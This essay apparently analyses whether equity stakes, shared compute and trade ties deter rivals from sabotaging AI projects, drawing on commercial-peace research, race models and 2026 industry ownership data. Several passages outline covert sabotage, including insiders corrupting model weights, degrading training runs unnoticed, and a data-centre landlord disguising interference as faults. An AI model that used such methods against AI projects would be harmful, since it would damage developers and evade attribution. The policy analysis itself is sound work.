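# Economic interdependence and cross-ownership as a deterrent to sabotage between AI rivals

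## How economic ties might deter an attack on a rival's AI project

Economic interdependence is one proposed safeguard against sabotage between AI rivals. A state or company that would lose money if a competitor's project failed has some reason not to attack it. Rivals could create or preserve that incentive through ownership, shared equipment and trade. The proposal draws on the theory of commercial peace, which holds that trade and investment between states make war between them less likely. Montesquieu argued for the theory in the eighteenth century, and since about 1980 political scientists have tested it on records of disputes between states. Most of the evidence therefore concerns military and territorial disputes, and how far it applies to attacks on computer networks and data centres is an open question.

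### What sabotage would involve

Sabotage here means deliberately disabling, delaying or degrading a rival's AI project, whether by cyberattack, through insiders, by physical damage or by cutting off supplies. An insider could corrupt the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that largely make up the model. An attacker could also target compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) or the power stations and chip factories that compute depends on.

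In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) forecast that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They argue that if a state built superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task) and kept control of it, the state might gain weapons that left every other state at its mercy. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would be worse off either way, so they have a motive to stop the project before it finishes.

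Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures against a rival's AI project, starting with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or chip production, and hackers make chips fail more often or degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the victim may not realise that anyone has interfered. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, as a precedent. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They consider these measures useful because fear of sabotage should discourage a state from bidding for AI dominance. Economic ties strong enough to remove that fear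 would also remove this restraint.

One serious doubt about the forecast is that the saboteur would also have a great deal to fear. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney points out that China would risk fierce retaliation if it attacked American projects, and that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with one another. Delaney estimates only about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by six months or more, even if China expected American superintelligence to end its standing as a great power. That estimate is one researcher's judgement. Fear of escalation weighs heavily on a government considering missiles, but much less on one considering hacking, which states already do to one another. Financial ties therefore have most to add against low-level attacks, where the attacker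 hopes to stay hidden.

### Three kinds of tie, and who pays

An equity stake is a share in a company's ownership, with or without votes, that gains or loses value with the company. Cross-ownership means that at least one rival owns a stake in another. If saboteurs cripple a laboratory, its shareholders lose money. A competitor that owns 10 per cent takes a tenth of the fall in value, which its own shareholders ultimately bear. The state that ordered the attack may lose only some tax revenue, unless a government fund owns the shares or the private owners can influence ministers.

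When two rival developers share compute, either in the same data centre or on the same machines, an attacker that disables the cooling stops its own side's training run as well as its rival's. The developers lose time and capacity, the operator loses revenue, and a government loses directly only if its own projects run there. Sharing compute doesn't protect against an insider who corrupts one tenant's weights, because this does not harm the other tenant.

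Interdependent supply chains spread losses most widely. If one country makes advanced chips and another refines the minerals that go into them, a dispute that stops both flows hurts manufacturers, their workers and their customers. It eventually hurts the state too, by reducing tax receipts and arms production. But covert sabotage of a single training run need not interrupt any shipments. These losses occur only if the victim finds out and cuts off trade in return, or if the attack damages a factory that both sides need.

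### How a tie could hold an attacker back

The oldest explanation of why trade promotes peace is opportunity cost, the income a party gives up by attacking a partner it profits from. A state that earns a lot from a rival's AI industry should need a stronger reason to damage it. This deterrent is weaker the more the state minds falling behind, because a government may accept a large loss to avoid that.

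Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argue that opportunity cost by itself should usually make no difference to whether states fight. They imagine two states, A and B, in dispute over $100, each with an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost B somewhere between $0 and $40, and only B knows the figure. B can expect $50 from a fight, less a cost that averages $20, so A offers $30. If B's costs are low, it refuses and fights. Now suppose that peace also brings each side $10 from trade. B has more to lose, but A knows this and cuts its offer to $20. The offer and the trade together are still worth $30 to B, so B fights in the same circumstances as before, and the only effect of the trade is to give A a better bargain. Trade would deter B if losing it were so damaging that B would accept any terms to avoid the loss, which Gartzke, Li and Boehmer think likely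 only in minor disputes.

In an AI race, A's offer corresponds to how aggressively the leader develops AI. A laboratory that knows its rival would lose billions by sabotaging it can attempt a larger training run or keep more of its work secret, until the rival is as tempted to attack as it was before the two had economic ties. The argument is weaker if the leader sets its pace for other reasons, such as a race mainly against companies in its own country.

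It also depends on how the two sides bargain. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, assume that governments choose the best negotiating procedure open to them and that either can walk out at any point. In their model the probability that a dispute escalates to war is

1 − (P − W)² / (4V² × w₁ × w₂)

where P is the two countries' combined welfare in peace, W is their combined welfare in war, w₁ and w₂ are what each expects from war on its own, and V measures how much each knows that the other does not. The gap between P and W is the total opportunity cost of fighting. Trade between the two countries widens it, and the risk of war falls. So theory alone does not settle whether opportunity cost deters.

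Gartzke and colleagues believe that economic ties keep the peace mainly by letting governments send costly signals of resolve. Governments in a dispute have reason to bluff, and wars can begin because neither side knows whether the other is serious. A government that damages a tie it profits from shows that it is serious, since a bluffer would be less willing to accept the loss. In November 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Washington had put a shared monetary system at risk, and never had to decide whether to use force.

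The method requires that governments be able to interrupt the tie, and that the interruption hurt both sides. An alarmed government might order its companies to suspend work at a shared data centre or hold back a shipment of components. The rival would see that the alarm was real and could slow down, or admit inspectors, before anyone turned to sabotage. But cutting off supplies is itself sabotage when the purpose is to cripple the project, and the rival may be unable to tell a warning from an attack. Suspending a contract also shows only how worried a government is, and does not help it find out whether the worry is justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the United States and China could badly misjudge each other's progress. In January 2025, American officials said they were surprised by R1, a model from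 the Chinese company DeepSeek that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts.

An economic hostage is an asset placed where a rival can seize or destroy it, and the threat of that punishment deters its owner from attacking. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), used the ancient practice of exchanging hostages to explain how enemies can make promises that each will believe. Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business, where a buyer can give its supplier something that the buyer will forfeit if it breaks the contract. Williamson also warned that a holder who covets the hostage may find a pretext for keeping it, so an owner choosing between assets it values equally should offer the one the holder wants less.

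A Chinese state fund's shares in an American laboratory would be a hostage of this kind, and so would an American company's data centre in China. The host government has to impose the loss, either by freezing the asset, which blocks the owner from using it without taking title to it, or by expropriating it, which takes it away with or without compensation. The government must first establish who carried out the attack, which may be impossible after covert sabotage. Williamson's warning suggests that advanced chips would make poor hostages, because a government short of compute would welcome an excuse to keep them.

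Interdependence may also change who has influence inside a country. Gartzke and colleagues summarise work by the political scientist Etel Solingen, who argues that domestic coalitions with international interests build ties across borders and grow stronger at home as a result. In an AI rivalry, such a coalition might include chip designers, cloud companies and investors with money in the other country's laboratories. Gartzke and colleagues also cite Paul Papayoanou, who warns that business interests tend to restrain a power that is content with the existing order, and that a discontented rival can exploit this by threatening to cut the ties. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because companies cannot lobby against a hacking operation they have never heard of, as they could against a trade war. They have to act earlier, by influencing the general policy under which officials approve such operations.

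### The statistical record

Researchers usually test the idea of commercial peace by tracking pairs of states year by year and checking whether pairs with closer economic ties had fewer militarised disputes. A militarised dispute is a threat, display or use of military force by one government against another. It counts as a war if it causes at least a thousand battle deaths.

Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, found that trade reduced disputes over the period from 1885 to 1992. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in the earlier *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod*, examined 19,752 pair-years between 1950 and 1985, covering only neighbours and pairs that included a major power. They measured trade between the two states as a share of the less dependent state's national income, because they considered that state freer to attack. Neighbours with average characteristics had a 9.3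 per cent chance of a dispute in any year. Raising trade by one standard deviation lowered the chance to 6.5 per cent, though the trade estimate was only marginally significant.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 1870 to 1938, using 14,341 pair-years that included 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence was associated with fewer disputes, but extensive interdependence was associated with more, and disputes were most likely where dependence was extreme, whether mutual or one-sided. Barbieri found no effect on wars, though 14 wars is a very small sample for detecting one.

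Investment resembles an equity stake more closely than trade does. For 1951 to 1985, Gartzke and colleagues added two measures of it, foreign direct investment relative to the size of the economy and the government's openness to movements of capital. An increase of one standard deviation in both cut the yearly chance of a new dispute between neighbours from 1.05 per cent to 0.28 per cent. This is the most encouraging estimate in the literature for the idea that cross-ownership prevents attacks, but it has limits. Missing data reduced the sample to 2,133 pair-years, about a tenth of the number available for trade. More importantly, the investment figure covers each state's dealings with the whole world, so a country could score highly without owning anything in its rival. It also excludes portfolio investment, the passive holding of shares and bonds, because there was too little data. The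 result suggests that governments exposed to nervous investors are careful about starting disputes, but it doesn't show that they spare the companies they partly own.

Ties to third parties can weaken the deterrent effect of a tie between two rivals. Martin and colleagues studied 223,788 yearly observations of pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, including 1,223 conflicts, and separated each pair's trade with each other from their trade with everyone else. Trade with each other lowered the risk of conflict, but trade with everyone else raised it, because a country with many other partners loses less if conflict ends its trade with one of them. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimate that the growth of both kinds of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly risk by 21 per cent, from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent. By the same reasoning, a developer that can rent compute from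 five suppliers risks little by sabotaging one of them, and a shareholder with money in every leading laboratory may hardly notice the failure of one.

The net effect was extremely small beyond 2,000 kilometres, and China and the United States are much further apart than that. The authors attribute this pattern to neighbours having more to quarrel about, such as borders and minorities. A contest over AI does not depend on a shared border, so the finding is weak evidence about it either way.

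Several differences between the studies help explain why they disagree. Barbieri's measure of interdependence reflects how prominent each partner is in a state's trade, and Gartzke and colleagues suspect that this measure produced the unusual result. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Countries close together both trade more and fight more, so trade can appear to cause conflict that is due to proximity. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) addressed a later version of Barbieri's work, along with other criticisms, and maintained that trade still reduced conflict between 1950 and 1992. Their own data are incomplete, since they had trade figures for only 61 per cent of pairs in the years before the Second World War and dropped all but the first year of each world war.

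Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because hostility reduces trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that a military conflict cuts trade between the two sides by more than a third, and that trade takes about 17 years to recover. A simple comparison could therefore mistake low trade that resulted from conflict for a cause of it. When they used several methods to deal with this problem, their finding that trade with third parties raises the risk of conflict held up well. The finding that matters for a deliberate tie, that trade between the two rivals lowers the risk, was statistically less secure.

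None of these studies measures sabotage. Russett and colleagues count a dispute only if it is explicit and overt, and Oneal and Russett note that their data exclude covert operations, so neither would count an operation like Stuxnet. The figures cover states, not companies, and concern the upper part of the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such as missile strikes and open threats. Economic ties might even shift rivalry to lower rungs, which these studies do not count. Gartzke and colleagues cite earlier work by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, who found that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarised conflicts than other pairs but more non-militarised ones. If something similar holds between AI rivals, an economic tie could make a strike on a data centre less likely while leaving tampering with a training run as attractive as before, or more so.

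## How large a stake would have to be

Records of military disputes cannot show how much of a rival's AI project a state or company would have to own before it lost interest in sabotaging it. Simple arithmetic can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose that A owns a share σ of its rival B's project, and that the project will succeed unless A sabotages it. The calculation needs seven more quantities:

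- V, the value of the project if it succeeds
- h, the chance that A could still collect its share by then
- L, the harm that A expects from B's success, expressed in money
- p, the chance that sabotage works
- C, the cost of carrying it out
- q, the chance that B identifies A as the attacker
- R, the cost to A of B's retaliation

If A leaves the project alone, it can expect hσV in profit and L in harm. Sabotage has a chance p of removing both. On average, then, an attack gains A p(L − hσV) and costs it C + qR. The stake deters A when the gain is no larger than the cost, which rearranges to

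hσV ≥ L − (C + qR)/p

As an illustration, let V be $2,000 billion, σ 10 per cent, p 0.5 and C + qR $50 billion. Even without a stake, A would not attack to avoid a harm of less than $100 billion, because sabotage is expensive and may fail. If A is certain to collect, its shares add $200 billion to that limit, so it holds back as long as L is at most $300 billion. If h is only 0.2, the shares add $40 billion and the limit falls to $140 billion. These figures are not estimates for any real project. Keeping the other numbers the same, A would need the following stakes:

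| Harm A expects (L) | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| $300 billion | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| $500 billion | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| $1,000 billion | 45% | 90% | impossible |

h is likely to be lowest when L is highest. If B's project merely takes customers from A, courts and treaties remain in place and B will probably have to pay. If it gives B power over every other state, B can ignore its foreign shareholders. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note a similar danger for companies that pledge to give away AI profits, since a winner may become able to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. The treatment of Russian and Western assets since February 2022 suggests how far h can fall even when neither side has such power.

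Better attribution can partly replace ownership. Suppose the $50 billion consists of $10 billion for the operation and a one-in-five chance of retaliation costing $200 billion. Doubling the chance of identification would raise the harm A tolerates by $80 billion, as much as another 4 per cent of the shares would if A were certain to collect. Improving attribution that much may be hard, as the attack on the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed. B's government can also use the shares as part of the punishment. If it permanently freezes them whenever it identifies A, A risks losing its profit on them even when the sabotage fails, and the limit in the example rises from $300 billion to $340 billion.

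A private holding does less to deter a government that cares only about its tax revenue. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, a 10 per cent private stake gives the government a limit of $140 billion, the same as for an owner with a one-in-five chance of collecting. Any owner could also sell its stake before attacking, unless a lock-up prevented the sale.

Assuming that B will succeed if left alone often overstates how useful sabotage is. If B has only an even chance of success, half of all successful attacks will destroy a project that would have failed anyway, and the limit rises to $400 billion. The limit falls back towards $300 billion as B's success becomes more certain, so the same stake deters less as the project nears completion. Also, many attacks would only delay B. A delay matters most if it lets A win instead, and L then has to include the prize that A would otherwise miss.

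### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A may also object to B's profits because B can turn them into power. Political scientists call an advantage measured against a rival's position a relative gain. *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (Grieco 1988) argues that concern for relative gains can stop states from cooperating even when both would profit. Grieco quotes Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?" because, if a gain is divided two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others pulling ahead, whether or not they want to get ahead themselves.

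Suppose that A values an outcome by taking its own gain and subtracting k times B's. When the project succeeds, A receives σV and B keeps (1 − σ)V. A welcomes B's success only if σV is at least k(1 − σ)V, and therefore only if

σ ≥ k/(1 + k)

The threshold is 20 per cent for k = 0.25 and 50 per cent for k = 1. It doesn't depend on V, so a more profitable project doesn't make A any more willing to see it succeed. A higher V strengthened deterrence in the first calculation because L stayed the same, but here B's gain grows in proportion to A's. If A doubts it could collect on its stake, the threshold rises, because hσ replaces σ. With k = 0.25 and h = 0.2, A would have to own the entire project.

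Grieco's own formula is milder. According to Lieshout (1992), *Neo-institutional realism*, a state subtracts from its own gain k times the gap between the two gains, rather than k times the rival's whole gain. The threshold then becomes k/(1 + 2k), which is 17 per cent for k = 0.25, a third for k = 1, and never more than half. In Lieshout's example, a state would gain 25 units from a deal and its partner 60. With k = 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considers this result a flaw, because Grieco also wrote that states will decline arrangements that benefit their partners more.

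Lieshout also criticises Grieco for overlooking what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A state may dislike a lopsided alliance and still join it to avoid destruction by a common enemy. Similarly, A might gladly accept 5 per cent of B's project because B will go ahead anyway. But A could accept the shares and still prefer that the project fail, so its acceptance doesn't make the stake a deterrent.

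Even if A would prefer B to fail, it might not attack because sabotage costs too much. If B's relative gain is the only harm, L equals k(1 − hσ)V, and the first inequality gives the stake that would deter an attack. With the costs in the earlier example and h = 1, A needs a stake of 16 per cent instead of 20 when k = 0.25, and 47.5 per cent instead of 50 when k = 1. These reductions are small because sabotage costs little compared with the $2,000 billion prize.

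Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but finds that they matter much less among several. One reason is that a state that turns down a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal offered a further proof in their exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the disputed assumptions.

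Snidal's reply is not very reassuring if the prize is lasting military superiority. A race in which only the United States and China have a serious chance is close to the two-state case, where Snidal agrees with Grieco. Adding competitors may not help much either, because A gains little from keeping pace with the others if B's victory would put A and every other state at B's mercy.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because they inherently prefer being ahead. One important constraint is how much they would lose by fighting. If they would lose little enough for war to be a real option, a partner that gains more from cooperation now can use that advantage to attack later. An essay published on E-International Relations concludes from this that cooperation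 has poor prospects where states would lose little by fighting, and better prospects where they would lose so much that war is ruled out.

In Powell's view, k depends on what B could do with its AI. If A's nuclear weapons would still make an attack on A ruinous, then B's lead is mostly commercial, so k may be low and a stake of 10 or 20 per cent could be enough. If the AI could disable those weapons or defend B against them, k would be very high and no minority stake would satisfy A. The reply therefore works for ordinary commercial AI but not for the kind of project that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage.

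Powell later examined preventive war, in which a state attacks before its position gets worse. According to notes on that work at adambrown.info, the problem arises when power is shifting, neither side can commit to a future division of benefits, and each can secure a share now by force. Sabotaging a project that is about to succeed would fit this description closely. An equity stake cannot solve the problem by itself, because it is also a promise about future benefits.

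### Sharing the prize in a race

Ownership might also make the race less reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that it succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

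In the model, success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (losing is as bad as disaster). The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to defeat.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, to just under 0.05. Losing is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25, which is 0.05, so the second team doesn't try. Overtaking would become worthwhile if the leader took any more care, so the leader keeps its safety at 0.25 and wins with a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

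Bova and colleagues add a pledge by every team to give away a share τ of the prize if it wins. The money goes to good causes, and d is the enmity that the teams feel towards those recipients. The pledge multiplies the enmity between the teams by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Although the leader gives away half the prize, its expected payoff, including the value it places on the donations, rises from 0.25 to 0.405. The second team's rises from 0.05 to 0.225. If the teams disliked the recipients as much as they disliked disaster, the multiplier would be 1, and the pledge would halve both teams' expected payoffs without making the race safer.

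An equity stake pays the rival itself, whom the winner dislikes, and not a cause that both can tolerate. Adapting the model to two teams that each own a share τ of the other gives a safety level of

lead × (1 − τe)/(e(1 − 2τ))

again up to a maximum of 1. In the same example, stakes of 10 per cent raise safety only from 0.25 to 0.29, and stakes of 20 per cent raise it to 0.35. Complete safety requires about 42 per cent. At half, neither team would care who won, and the two would in effect have merged their finances.

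Shareholders often receive information about a company, and in this model information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 0.8 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 59 per cent if everyone knows them all. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that a competitor which overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A team that learns it is far behind may also give up, which lowers the risk. Whether a shareholder's right to inspect the laboratory would calm the race probably depends on how close the race is.

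These versions let a trailing team cut its own precautions but not sabotage the leader. Suppose it could secretly sabotage the leader so that the two swapped places, with the same lead of 0.2. Without a pledge, sabotage would raise the team's payoff from 0.05 to 0.25, a gain of 0.20. With half the prize pledged to good causes, it would raise the payoff from 0.225 to 0.405, a gain of 0.18. The temptation hardly changes, because the pledge makes the race safer, and winning a safer race is worth more.

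Sharing is a stronger deterrent when an attack might end in war. If a failed attack left the saboteur with nothing, the saboteur would need more than a 20 per cent chance of success to take the risk without the pledge, and more than 56 per cent with it, because the pledge gives a losing team more to lose. Sharing would barely reduce the appeal of a hidden operation with little danger of retaliation.

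Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the prize. Profits can be divided, but a government could share half the income from a decisive weapon and still keep sole control of the weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. The prize may also be hardest to divide in such races.

Companies might also break their pledge. Bova and colleagues find that they would rarely want to abandon it after learning where they stood in the race, because they would lose the safety that came with it. Once the race is over, however, the winner has already benefited from everyone's caution, so it would need some other reason to pay.

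### Paying a laggard or sharing knowledge with it

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine whether two states could keep such a bargain when nobody can enforce it. In each period of their model, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both sides. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce a transformative AI that benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. The leader can try to keep the laggard out of the race by paying it or sharing older discoveries.

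A deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stop research can unravel. While the laggard does no research, it falls further behind, until it would have no reason to race even if the payments stopped. At that point the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this, so it plans to resume research just before then. The leader expects that and plans to stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so the two never make the deal. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

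Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one. The laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so the leader always has a reason to comply. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can work where payment fails if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. In other cases, only payment works. Slow discoveries can keep payment from unravelling because the last payment is then far in the future.

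Sharing also works only under narrow conditions. In one numerical example, the bargain holds only when the leading state is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries and accept a race it expects to win. In some cases, though, the bargain survives even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

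The historical model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that its record is complicated. Some research has found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

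An equity stake is more like the payments than the shared knowledge. If A accepts shares in B's laboratory and gives up its own research, it becomes less able each year to insist on its dividends. Also giving A access to B's technical discoveries would preserve more of A's bargaining power, but would bring A closer to building the dangerous system itself.

Stafford and Trager leave sabotage for future work. Including it might make payment more reliable, because a state too far behind to race might still be able to damage a data centre, which would give the leader a reason to keep paying. The threat of sabotage would then support the stake meant to prevent it, until the leader's AI became good enough to stop the attack.

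## American AI firms that own and host one another

Some American AI companies already own shares in their competitors, rent computers to them and sell their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed many of these arrangements when it listed its shares in November 2026. These arrangements are the closest existing example of rival developers having a financial stake in one another's success, though all the companies are subject to the same government.

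### Who owns whom

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, takes most of the following figures from Anthropic's final prospectus:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the offer price of $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Amount invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on its cloud | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
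| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |

When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running it had exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares. If the prospectus did not count these shares, both percentages fall by less than 0.2 points. Converting all of Amazon's convertible notes would raise its share to 23.6 per cent, but a cap on its holding currently prevents that.

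An attack that cut Anthropic's value by a third would cost Amazon and Google about $100 billion between them. It would do less damage to their cloud income, because Anthropic must pay them minimum sums whether or not it uses their computers. Only an attack that bankrupted Anthropic would put most of that income at risk.

Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares in Anthropic, although they stand to gain or lose a great deal from its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock, held mainly by business partners, that generally converts to ordinary voting stock when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A company run by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust appoints a majority of the directors.

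Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring Anthropic many of its customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The three companies keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices on their platforms. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes them as investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that they may put their own need for compute first, or use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it.

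Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft said it held about 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so the percentage has probably fallen. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, so Amazon has money in two developers that compete with each other and with its own models.

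Nvidia has invested even more widely. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A year later, Nvidia and Microsoft both bought shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Nvidia also invested in xAI, the developer of the Grok models, before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

### A landlord that is also a competitor

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had struggled to make the site work with its other data centres because of slow connections and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

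The lease soon grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators. In June, SpaceX reported a rent of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which also covered part of a second site. After the first three months, either side could give 90 days' notice to end the lease. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Neither side can give notice on one agreement before January 2027 or on the other before March, so the earliest exits are around the beginning of April and the end of May.

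SpaceX has come to rely on the rent. One customer supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). That made Anthropic a bigger customer than the US government. SpaceX's AI division earned its first profit in the same quarter. At $3.1 billion a month, the rent would make up about half of SpaceX's revenue if the company's other income stayed at the third-quarter level.

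Anthropic depends on SpaceX to a similar degree. If Bloomberg is right, the $5 billion was about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter, based on the spending figure in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Anthropic has other suppliers, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its total compute commitments at $895.4 billion. But Anthropic can't yet count on about $214 billion of this, because the deals include rights to cancel or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. It expects to make nearly all of those payments after September 2027. SpaceX could leave months before some of the replacement capacity exists.

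Whether SpaceX or Anthropic has more leverage over the other depends mainly on how scarce compute is. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel the lease and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the cancellation clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap. SpaceX had told the US securities regulator in June that a shortage of compute would let it find other customers easily. Google already rents capacity from SpaceX for about $920 million a month and, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026), can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

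During a shortage, the lease restrains Anthropic much more than it restrains SpaceX. SpaceX might also want the chips back for Grok, which is the danger Williamson saw in giving a hostage that the holder wants for itself. This is less likely at Colossus 1, which SpaceX has had trouble using.

As Anthropic's landlord, SpaceX could gain from sabotage that would lose a shareholder money. If someone sabotaged Anthropic's other data centres, Anthropic would need SpaceX more and might pay it a higher rent. SpaceX also has opportunities for sabotage that an ordinary competitor lacks, because its staff control the buildings, the power and the cooling. They could disguise deliberate interference as a fault, although repeated faults at SpaceX's site would soon make it the obvious suspect.

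In July Musk promised not to seriously harm Anthropic by cutting off its service, even though the company is a competitor, according to 中财网's *马斯克力赞Anthropic AI领先 承诺不中断巨额算力供应* (2026). He pointed out that SpaceX had launched competitors' satellites without raising its prices. The promise is informal, and once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can lawfully leave for any reason.

### Why a shareholder competes less hard

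Economists have studied competitors' stakes in one another mostly because such stakes may raise prices. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, explain that a company normally keeps the whole gain from taking a rival's customer, but if it owns part of the rival, it also bears part of the rival's loss.

Suppose Google wins a customer from Anthropic, and that customer is worth $100 in profit to either company. Google gains $100 but loses $13.40 through its shares in Anthropic, so it has about 13 per cent less reason to cut prices or improve Gemini to win that customer. If only one in four of Google's new customers comes from Anthropic, the average loss falls to $3.35 per new customer.

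O'Brien and Salop distinguish control of a company from a share in its profits. Anthropic's managers control Anthropic, which gets no share of Google's profits, so they have no reason to compete less hard with Gemini. Prices could rise most if an owner controlled a rival but held only a small share of its profits, which O'Brien and Salop show can harm competition more than a full merger. The owner could make the rival raise its prices, gain the customers who left, and bear only a small part of the rival's loss.

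Control of this kind would also let an owner sabotage a rival at little loss to itself. An owner with most of the votes but 15 per cent of the profits could order the rival to abandon a training run and bear only 15 per cent of the loss. A stake meant to deter sabotage is therefore safer if it carries no votes, as is the case with the Amazon and Google stakes.

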